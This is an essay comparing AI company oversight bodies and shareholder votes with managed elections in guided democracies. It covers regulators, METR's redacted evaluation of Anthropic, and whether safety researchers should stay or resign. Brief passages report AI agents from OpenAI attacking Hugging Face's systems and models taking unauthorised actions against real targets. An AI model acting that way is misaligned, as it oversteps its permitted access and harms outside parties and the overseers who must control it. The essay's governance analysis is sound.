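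Meta worked with Stanford University on a Community Forum in 2023, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. They received briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts, so they were probably better informed than most voters. Meta promised to consider their views but did not have to adopt any of them. It is hard to trace a particular rule in Meta's AI products to the forum.

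A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that making a process binding before it is good enough can commit a company to a bad decision, for instance if the participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. They suggest a company could use different levels for different questions, such as L2 for releasing a new model and L4 for the rules it is trained on. In their exercises, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta asked the public only how a model should answer people, not whether the company should train or release a more dangerous one.

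## Where the comparison between states and AI companies fails

Meta's annual meeting and Suharto's elections have one obvious thing in common: a great many people voted, and one man's position was never in doubt. It takes an argument to get from that resemblance to a conclusion about how AI companies work. Critics of the companies use parts of this argument, though none seems to have stated it in full:

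1. AI companies have formal bodies of self-government, such as boards, trusts and committees, and leave them intact.
2. The controller shapes who votes and what they vote on.
3. The results do not alter policy.
4. The votes still earn the company legitimacy.
5. A company that resembles a guided democracy in these ways will resemble it in others, so the lessons of guided democracies carry over.

The claims about bodies, voters, results and legitimacy are factual, and whether they hold varies from company to company. Even if all of them hold for a company, the lessons from states may not carry over, because states and companies may differ in some way that matters more.

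### How well the facts fit

Indonesia's 1945 constitution declared that sovereignty belonged to the people, so an election that could not remove Suharto from the presidency fell short of the constitution's own standard. Company law, by contrast, leaves the running of the business to the board, so a shareholder vote with no effect on strategy is working as intended. It is therefore unfair to compare most annual meetings to Suharto's elections. The comparison is fairer when a company has presented a body as a check on itself, as Anthropic has with its Trust and OpenAI with its safety committee, because people can hold the company to its own description.

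The controller's power over who votes also varies. Musk can elect most of SpaceX's board by himself, but Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and OpenAI's directors did the same in 2023. Investors in a controlled company could also read the terms before they bought shares. Control over what gets voted on is more widespread. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rule that clearly requires its overseers to vote before it trains a dangerous model, so even overseers who are independent of management may never be asked to vote on the decision.

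It is much harder to say whether results alter policy. The political scientists who found that elections endanger autocrats had 259 regimes to compare. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, their oversight bodies are mostly a few years old, and the most important votes are secret. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish much. The claim that results change nothing is close to true at Meta, where the founder outvotes everyone else, but it is unproven for Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's committee.

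Competition can also make a vote futile, even if the controller respects the result. Suppose a safety committee delays a model and a rival releases an equally dangerous one the same month. The vote changed the company's policy, but the public faces much the same risk as it would have without the delay. An honest count and a free agenda would not help, since the committee has no authority over the rival.

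It is unclear who would see an AI company as more legitimate because of its votes. Probably few of Claude's users have heard of the Trust, and investors have often bought shares with little or no voting power. Meta's annual meeting surely does little for Zuckerberg's reputation. Oversight bodies matter more to regulators, safety researchers and people deciding where to work. OpenAI is the clearest case, because two attorneys general accepted its restructuring only after it agreed to leave the non-profit in control. But they also demanded powers they could enforce, so this is a poor example of a company gaining legitimacy from an empty vote.

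### Revolts, coups and resignations

The ruler in Leventoğlu and colleagues' model fears a revolt by citizens or a coup by the elites around him. A chief executive worries instead that staff will leave, investors will stop paying for computing power, customers will switch, or a rival will build a better model first. A revolt needs many people to act together, but a researcher with a better offer can leave whatever anyone else does, so management has to satisfy such people individually and all year round. The letter that OpenAI's staff signed in 2023 was unusual because they threatened to leave together.

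Rulers have five uses for a managed election, and not all of them have a counterpart in a company. One is gathering information, but companies have sales figures, usage records and a share price, and they can ask their staff. At Anthropic, employees answered informal polls with emoji reactions to a message. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, treated the figure as very loose evidence. Employees might be less frank about whether the chief executive should slow down, but management hardly needs a formal vote to find out what they think.

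A ruler can also use a landslide to deter rivals. At a company without a majority holder, a large vote for the board similarly deters investors who want to replace the directors, since they can see that they would lose. A founder with most of the votes, such as Zuckerberg, gains nothing from it because everyone already knows he cannot lose. The count only shows how many other shareholders oppose him.

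Power-sharing has a closer counterpart in AI companies. Elites can use an election to remove a ruler who breaks his bargain with them, which gives him a reason to keep it. Anthropic's seven co-founders have a similar bargain, because directing their 50.1% takes a majority of the seven, so the chief executive can't do it alone. But founders can also write their bargains into contracts and sue to enforce them. A dictator's elites have no court that would enforce the deal, so they depend much more on the vote.

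Co-optation works in almost the same way in AI companies as in states. Rulers give opponents seats, money and a little influence over policy. According to some of the research that Leventoğlu and colleagues review, opponents who take part willingly also make the ruler look more legitimate and discredit the opposition. An AI company can appoint a respected outsider to a committee or adopt one of the public's suggestions. Paul Christiano's knowledge of AI safety probably makes OpenAI's safety committee better at its job, but his reputation may also make the company look safer than it is. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger while the committee's votes are secret.

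A dictator who gives up power may face prison or death, so he benefits greatly from an election that lets him leave safely. The head of an AI company gets no real equivalent, because a dismissed chief executive usually keeps his shares and finds other work anyway. Microsoft offered Sam Altman a job within three days of his dismissal from OpenAI.

A company therefore has less reason than a ruler to stage a vote. If it creates a trust or committee, it probably wants to win over critics, recruits and regulators, or to bind its own future leaders. Only a company that wants to win over outsiders has much reason to keep the trust or committee weak.

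### Courts and regulators

Leventoğlu and colleagues assume that no binding rule stops people in an autocracy from using force, so violence ultimately settles disputes. In companies, a judge settles disputes, or the parties reach a settlement based on how they expect the judge to rule. Zuckerberg held most of Facebook's votes in 2017 but still dropped his plan for non-voting shares days before a trial, while no Indonesian court could have put Suharto under similar pressure. Rulers who ignored or reversed the result of a vote are therefore a poor guide to what a company can do, at least where somebody has the right to sue.

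Courts seldom review companies' decisions about safety. They mostly protect investors, and they defer to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest. Securities law is similarly limited. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, which gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe its Trust and its risks accurately, but a company that honestly discloses a risk can still take it.

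The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose relations with Congress Weingast and Moran studied, opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. It subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives in late October. The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, so a company is probably most exposed if it misled customers about its safeguards.

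Such an inquiry can still change how a company governs itself. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy and required an independent privacy committee on its board. Even with his majority of shareholder votes, Zuckerberg could not abolish that committee, because a federal order had created it. A similar order on AI safety would be stronger than anything shareholders have won at Meta, but the inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI has not yet led to one.

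The state sometimes pushes an AI company to be less cautious. Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the litigation. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

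Anthropic could sue the government and win part of the argument, which Russia's Yabloko could not. But the designation penalised the company for trying to limit how others used its model. The founders' power, the Trust and the company's public benefit status did not protect it from such a large customer. An outside check can therefore constrain a company and still work against the purpose its internal overseers are meant to protect.

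Laws written for AI regulate safety decisions more directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also give the state reports of serious safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company still writes the promise and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer that builds an equally capable model with less computing may not be covered.

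The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and, if necessary, order them to restrict or withdraw a model. This gives officials whom no founder appoints real power over release. They have less power over a model that a company trains and uses only in its American offices, and most of the disputed decisions of 2026 were about training.

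### What METR could see

Regulators usually learn about a risk from the company's own documents. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access, whereas opposition witnesses at Indonesian polling stations often could not get a permit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, on the grounds that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

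METR had already published findings critical of Anthropic. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research carried out by AI. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. The terms of an October review of a different risk let Anthropic veto or redact it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) records that Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions.

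The next assessment concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because each model may help to build a more capable successor. Brinsa reports that from August to October METR talked to researchers and saw unreleased models' benchmark scores and internal measurements from training, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

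According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to say where a redaction mattered. Anthropic argued that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's argument has some force, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect a commercial secret, and outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence was withheld for each reason.

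The access did reveal a difference that the public version of Anthropic's report had obscured. According to Brinsa, the public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double, while the private version said it was plausibly more than double. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

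Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The review may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have been planning it anyway. Readers of the August report had waited about three months for a fuller account. If research is moving twice as fast as before, that is enough time for as much progress as used to take six months.

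Evaluators also have no standard as clear as the one election observers use, which is whether the announced total matches the ballots. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree about whether a model was safe, even with full access and no redactions.

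METR also has no vote. It can embarrass Anthropic, but it can't stop a training run. METR's findings would have more force if Anthropic gave the unredacted version to its directors and trustees. The stated reason for the redactions does not rule this out, because it concerns rival developers, not the company's own overseers.

### Whether a company governs its staff

A company may resemble a state because it governs the people who work for it. *Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) defends, with qualifications, the parallel-case argument that if democracy is justified in the state, it is justified in the workplace too. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson called firms under unregulated capitalism small dictatorships. Managers monitor their workers closely, restrict their freedom of speech and can punish disobedience with dismissal, a kind of instant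 exile. She calls a government private if it treats its decisions as none of its subjects' business.

In 2016, the political theorists Hélène Landemore and Isabelle Ferreras rejected six objections to the analogy: that firms and states have different ends, that shareholders own the firm, that workers consent to its authority, that workers can leave, that they lack the expertise to run it, and that firms are too fragile for democracy. A common answer to the ownership objection is that a share gives its holder certain rights in a company but no natural right to command people. On expertise, defenders of workplace democracy point out that citizens are not experts either and elect people to govern for them.

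Critics of the comparison have mainly objected that firms cannot use force and that employees can leave. The philosopher Jan Narveson observed that the state can send men with guns and a firm cannot. Richard Arneson thought the most significant difference was that people choose their employer. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that firms have any authority. They argued that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you a particular brand of tuna, because either side can end the arrangement.

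*Little Republics* (González-Ricoy 2021) argues that a worker who quits has not dismissed the boss, who still runs the firm. González-Ricoy accepts that leaving a job is usually easier than leaving a country but doubts that this excuses unchecked power. A dictatorship with open borders is not much less objectionable than an equally ruthless one with closed borders. People can move out of a town quite easily, but that does not justify letting a mayor rule without checks. Government decisions about public land or a public apology need democratic control even though they coerce nobody, so the need for democracy does not depend on coercion.

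Another objection is that workers already have a say because they elect the government that regulates companies. González-Ricoy replies that a people could freely elect an all-powerful president for life, and the office would still not be democratic. He concludes that firms need checks comparable to those on legitimate states, unless there are stronger reasons against them. Efficiency is one possible reason. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that workers with seats on the board would turn the firm's assets into benefits for themselves. González-Ricoy accepts that efficiency should influence the rules, but not that it overrides everything else.

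His argument is convincing for a call-centre worker in a town with few employers. It is less convincing for a leading AI researcher, who is closer to his privileged exception, the actor Gérard Depardieu, who quickly obtained Russian citizenship and could leave France. Rival companies would hire most such researchers within days, so these researchers need less protection from management than most workers do, and they already have considerable power without a formal vote.

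Giving employees a vote might not make an AI company safer. Ferreras has proposed a firm with two chambers, one for investors and one for workers, in which major decisions need the support of both. *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* warns that the chambers could deadlock, and that good management is hard to define once shareholder profit is no longer the standard. Judging by the 2023 staff letter, a workers' chamber at OpenAI would almost certainly have sided with Altman. Workplace democracy would represent the staff, whose interests can differ from the public's as much as the investors' do.

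### People who cannot leave

An AI model can affect people who do not use it, and they cannot opt out by cancelling a subscription as users can. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the startup had not agreed to the risk and could not have avoided it by choosing another supplier. The same is true of a patient whose hospital loses its records to a hacker using an AI model.

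These people have a stronger complaint than employees in one respect, because they didn't consent and can't opt out. In another respect they are less like subjects of a state, because the company gives them no orders. They are more like residents of a town downwind of a chemical plant. As González-Ricoy notes, even economists who oppose most rules on employers generally accept rules on firms that dump toxic waste, since markets handle such harms badly. The case for outside control of dangerous AI therefore doesn't depend on whether a company is like a state.

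Comparing AI companies to guided democracies overstates how much say people have if they are affected by AI but own no shares. Indonesians under Suharto could vote, even if their votes could not remove him, whereas these people have no vote in any of the companies. A closer parallel is nineteenth-century Britain before it widened the franchise, when property owners elected a parliament that made laws for everyone. An honest count and a free choice of candidates would have helped Indonesians a great deal, but making Meta's or Anthropic's shareholder votes perfectly fair would not help people who own no shares.

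People affected by AI companies can usually influence them most through the votes they have as citizens. Californians can vote for the legislators who regulate AI companies and for the attorney general who enforces OpenAI's commitments. Kenyans have access to the same models but can't vote in Sacramento, Washington or Brussels. Public consultations can include people from different countries, as Meta's forum did, but they have so far left the decision with the company.

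### Protecting a company from its own voters

Guided democracies shield the ruler from the people the government is supposed to serve. But a company's shareholders mostly want a return on their money, while the public benefit that Anthropic and OpenAI promise is supposed to reach people who own no shares. Shielding management from shareholders could therefore protect the company's purpose.

Shareholders' interests can differ greatly from the world's. Suppose, for illustration, that a six-week delay costs a company $2 billion and lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in 10,000. If the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, the delay saves the world an average of $10 billion, or $8 billion after subtracting the company's loss. But if the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose no more than that on their shares, so the delay saves them an average of only $100 million.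 Shareholders who considered only the value of their shares would vote against the delay.

Real shareholders have more at stake than this. A catastrophe would harm them along with everyone else, and large investment funds own parts of thousands of companies that it would damage. A fund that considered these losses might well support the delay. Most votes by outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet opposed even a report on the risks of AI data, but those proposals were too narrow to show how investors would vote on a real danger.

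*Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder Theory* offers a more general reason for insulation. It argues that shareholder priority arose spontaneously from the structure of the economy, and that "good" firms therefore need special protection. Competition for capital is one way this could happen. A firm that gives up profit for other people's sake will find it harder to raise money than one that does not, and it may eventually change its policy or lose its independence, even if no investor dislikes its mission.

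Sukarno and Ayub Khan similarly claimed to be protecting their countries' interests from a badly designed vote. A founder may make this claim more sincerely and have a better case against the voters, but protection from a vote works equally well for a founder who is wrong or who later stops caring about the mission. Investors are an imperfect check on such a founder, but they are sometimes the only people with enough money and legal standing to take him to court.

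Much therefore depends on whether insulated founders answer to anyone else. Anthropic combines unequal voting rights, which strengthen the founders, with disinterested trustees, who are supposed to restrain them. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and the Harvard law scholar Roberto Tallarita discuss both arrangements and what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The trustees could protect the mission from investors without the founders' 50.1%, because no investor votes for the Trust's four directors. The founders' share adds control over the other three seats and most other shareholder votes, so the mission alone can justify it only if the founders are more reliable guardians than the trustees. Musk's 82% at SpaceX insulates him from investors at least as well, but SpaceX has no trust to restrain him.

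## Whether to take part in a vote that cannot change the outcome

An expert who joins a weak oversight body may strengthen it or only make it look stronger. Citizens face a similar choice when they decide whether to vote in an election held by an authoritarian government. Turkuler Isiksel and Thomas Pepinsky (2025) call this the democrat's dilemma. Even a vote for the opposition may help the ruler, who can cite the turnout as a sign of support. But anyone who abstains gives up a chance to register dissent and perhaps to win. Rulers do care about turnout. When few Iranians voted in the first round of the 2024 presidential election, the unelected supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, expressed disappointment and called participation a source of honour for the Islamic Republic.

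In a fair election, a vote for a party always makes that party slightly more likely to win. Under an authoritarian government, citizens also have to guess whether voting for the opposition will bring democracy closer or help the ruler last longer.

### Three reasons to vote

Some philosophers think voting in any large election is irrational, because one vote almost never decides the result. Isiksel and Pepinsky reply that voting is a joint effort, and that it makes sense to contribute if others do too. But a joint effort could still help the ruler, so they turn to three theories of why people in democracies should vote.

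The first theory appeals to justice. Citizens pay the taxes and obey the laws that keep a government running, so they share some responsibility for what it does, and voting is an easy way to oppose its injustices. This reasoning gives no clear answer under an authoritarian government, because voting may strengthen an unjust ruler, while abstaining may waste a peaceful chance to remove him. Someone who cares mainly about justice might do better to choose civil disobedience.

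According to the epistemic theory, majorities tend to make good decisions because they pool what many different people know. Pooling knowledge this way requires free debate and a real choice of policies, which authoritarian governments restrict. Isiksel and Pepinsky don't claim that citizens of such countries judge badly, and they think an authoritarian opponent may make it easier to see how to vote. But the result of a vote there will probably reflect the ruler's control more than the public's knowledge.

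Proceduralists value elections for treating citizens as equals, whatever the voters decide. A rigged election fails by this standard, but Isiksel and Pepinsky argue that it keeps some "residual democratic value". Voting is usually safer than protest, gives opponents a date to organize around, and may deny the ruler the supermajority he needs to change the constitution. It also preserves the habit of voting in case the country later becomes democratic. Apart from these effects, people who vote, even if they expect to lose, reaffirm that citizens have a right to choose their rulers.

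Isiksel and Pepinsky's objection to the argument from justice, that nobody knows whether voting will help or harm, also applies to the practical benefits. They answer that the benefit they mean is the survival of the democratic procedure. This is only partly convincing, because a high turnout that helps a ruler stay in power for another decade could also damage the procedure. The case for voting to reaffirm a principle doesn't depend on the consequences, but a citizen could reasonably decide that the gesture isn't worth the help it gives the ruler.

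Their argument also doesn't cover the most tightly managed elections. It applies only when there is a choice of candidates and some doubt about the result, and they accept that sham elections have no residual value. Hungary's April 2026 election clearly met these conditions, but Suharto's elections probably did not. When no democratic candidate is on the ballot, they suggest casting a blank or spoiled vote. After the Supreme Court removed Yabloko's list, this was one of the few options left to Russians who opposed the war.

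The opposition's chance of winning varies a good deal. Hern and Jacob's *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?* covers 105 elections from 1995 to 2024 in which a leader or party that was eroding democracy sought another term. The incumbents lost 22 of 54 elections in democracies (41%) and 8 of 51 in autocracies (16%). The second figure may overstate the opposition's chances, since a ruler who expects to lose can sometimes cancel the election.

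An unfair election may still bind people when the ruler loses it. *Nonideal democratic authority* (Kirshner, 2018) focuses on autocrats who lost, such as Sri Lanka's president in 2015. Kirshner argues that, under certain conditions, citizens must obey such a result because ignoring it would mean not treating their fellow citizens as equals. The bias in the rules arguably strengthens Kirshner's argument, because a ruler who loses under rules that favor him would probably have lost a fair election too. A victory under the same rules would give him a much weaker claim to govern.

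### How boycotts have fared

Opposition parties can also refuse to stand. *Threaten but Participate* (Frankel, 2010) examined 171 threatened and actual boycotts of national elections between 1990 and 2009. About 4% turned out well for the boycotting parties. In Venezuela in 2005, four parties that held 41 seats withdrew, and the government's side won every seat. Divided boycotts could be especially harmful to the opposition. Serbia's opposition agreed to boycott the 1997 election, but one of its leaders then decided to take part, and Slobodan Milošević's side won. Frankel thinks a united opposition would have won that election.

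Threatening a boycott worked better than carrying one out, at least when the government badly needed everyone to take part. Before South Africa's 1994 election, the Zulu leader Mangosuthu Buthelezi threatened to keep his party out. He won changes to the ballot and more autonomy for his region, and his party then took part and came first in that region.

Frankel found two situations in which actual boycotts could succeed. One is when the boycotting parties have wide support and combine the boycott with mass protests, as in Bangladesh, Peru and Thailand. The other is when a vote requires a quorum, or minimum attendance, as when Moldova's parliament tried to choose a president in 2000. The opposition stayed away and four attempts failed. But the Communists won the parliamentary election that followed and installed their candidate.

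Frankel's conclusion that boycotts are a bad idea is too strong for this evidence, because parties tend to boycott elections they expect to lose and would often have done badly anyway. Van Baalen, Bjarnesen and Olafsdottir (2026) make a similar point in *Why Election Boycotts May Not Be A Bad Idea?*, using data on boycotts from 1945 to 2024. *Election Boycotts and Hybrid Regime Survival*, a study of partly authoritarian regimes between 1981 and 2006, found that boycotts hastened these regimes' defeat at the polls but did not make their successors more competitive. A boycott can weaken the government even if it ruins the party that calls it.

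Some boycotts have more modest aims. Van Baalen, Bjarnesen and colleagues, in *Beyond Abstention*, accept that boycotts rarely win concessions or bring democracy, but argue that they can expose a ruler's unpopularity or protect opposition supporters.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly: OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the danger but believed they had to beat less careful rivals. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he did not call it fake.

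Two safety researchers who stayed at Anthropic largely agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The three researchers therefore disagreed much less about the danger than about whether to keep working at Anthropic.

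Joe Benton had recently left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes his former colleagues as facing a choice much like the democrat's dilemma. If they stop, less conscientious people may replace them, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

In October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. In his open letter, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), he grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try only to make their own part of it safe.

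Bengio admits that he ignored warnings about AI for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Researchers with valuable stock have at least as much reason to persuade themselves that they should stay. Bengio also has an interest, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and his letter invites people to join such efforts.

### What a participant gives and gets

Taking part in a company's governance can lend it credibility, give the participant information, and put them in a position to act when a conflict makes formal power matter. These effects vary greatly by role.

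| Role | Credibility lent | Information gained | Power in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | High, if known for independence | Depends on what management passes on | Can choose and remove directors |
| Independent director | High, if known for independence | Board papers, mostly confidential | A vote, occasionally decisive |
| Safety researcher | Mainly among recruits and other researchers | Direct experience of unreleased models | No vote, but can threaten to leave with others |
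| Outside shareholder | Very little | How other shareholders voted | None against a majority holder |
| Consulted user | Little, except as one of a large number | Very little, as most of it goes to the company | None |

People can stay without lending much credibility if they say openly what is wrong. Voters can't explain themselves on a ballot, but Hubinger could keep his job and tell the public that his employer had no plan. Nolan notes that resignations with dramatic warnings were already fairly common, and that this one differed because current staff confirmed parts of the warning. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan suggests that such concerns contributed to the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, though the companies' models had also taken unauthorised actions against real targets,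 which was reason enough to pause.

Inside information is most useful to someone who can act on it or pass it on. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, but employees usually can't publish what they see. Moving to an outside evaluator is an imperfect compromise between leaving and staying, since Anthropic could redact what METR published in October.

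When outside shareholders vote, they mainly give one another information. At Meta in 2026, a proposal for equal voting rights won 26.5% of the official count. If half of its supporters had boycotted the vote, the figure would have been about 15%, and Zuckerberg's position would have looked stronger.

The best reason for trustees and directors to stay is usually that they may be needed later. In 1989, two small parties allied with Poland's Communists could bring down the Communist government only because they still held seats. At OpenAI in 2023, Altman's dismissal needed all four directors who supported it. If one had resigned in protest a few months earlier, the other three could still have outvoted Altman and Brockman, but a replacement loyal to Altman would have produced a tie.

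This argument can also excuse staying forever. Suppose an independent director has a 4% chance each year of facing a dispute with the chief executive that her vote would decide. Over five years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. If she would give way to him half the time, the chance that she ever stops him falls to about 10%, though she lends the company her reputation for all five years. She could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her vote no or resign, and telling someone outside the company.

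Directors can occasionally do more by staying away than by voting. While Anthropic's board had an empty seat in 2026, the chief executive could break a 3–3 tie. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all seats, including empty ones. If that rule applied, the quorum was four of seven, and the Trust's three directors could have stayed away to prevent a vote they would have lost on the tiebreak. The tactic is risky where the quorum is low. In Poland in 1934, the government's bloc took advantage of the opposition's absence to pass its constitution.

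Researchers have no formal vote, so their power resembles a threatened boycott. The OpenAI staff who demanded Altman's return in 2023 won by threatening to leave together, and hardly any had to go. People who resign one at a time may weaken such a threat, because those who remain are probably the least willing to walk out. But management won't fear a walkout by people who have accepted that the race can't be stopped, and a few costly resignations might change management's mind.

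### Equal standing and other differences

Viehoff notes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that many people value democracy because it gives citizens an equal say in making the laws, even if it doesn't produce the best decisions. A citizen's vote therefore expresses equal standing, so casting it can have value even when it can't change the outcome. A trustee's vote doesn't express equal standing. Anthropic's trustees hold their power for a stated purpose, and a trustee who never uses it has neglected a duty, whereas a citizen who abstains has given up a right. Shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares, and employees usually have none. Facebook's user votes and ICANN's election were closer to a citizen's vote, because each person had one vote. For other voters, the case for taking part has to rest on its likely effects.

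Kirshner's argument is much weaker here for the same reason. OpenAI's staff helped to reverse the board's decision in 2023, but they overrode a small board that nobody outside it had elected, not a majority of their fellow citizens. The directors' legal authority and their duty to the charitable mission were better reasons to respect the dismissal.

A researcher also contributes far more to a company than a voter does to a government. Voting takes about an hour, while Coxon's full-time work helped make models more capable. The argument from justice, which does not settle what a voter should do, therefore applies more strongly to someone in his job. It is harder to apply to Hubinger, whose work is meant to make the models safer but may also help the company release them.

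Nobody else casts an abstaining citizen's vote, but someone who resigns from a job can be replaced. The effect of resigning therefore depends on how the replacement would behave, which depends partly on who chooses them. If a researcher resigns, Anthropic's management can hire one who is less worried about the risks. If a trustee resigned in protest, the remaining trustees would choose the successor.
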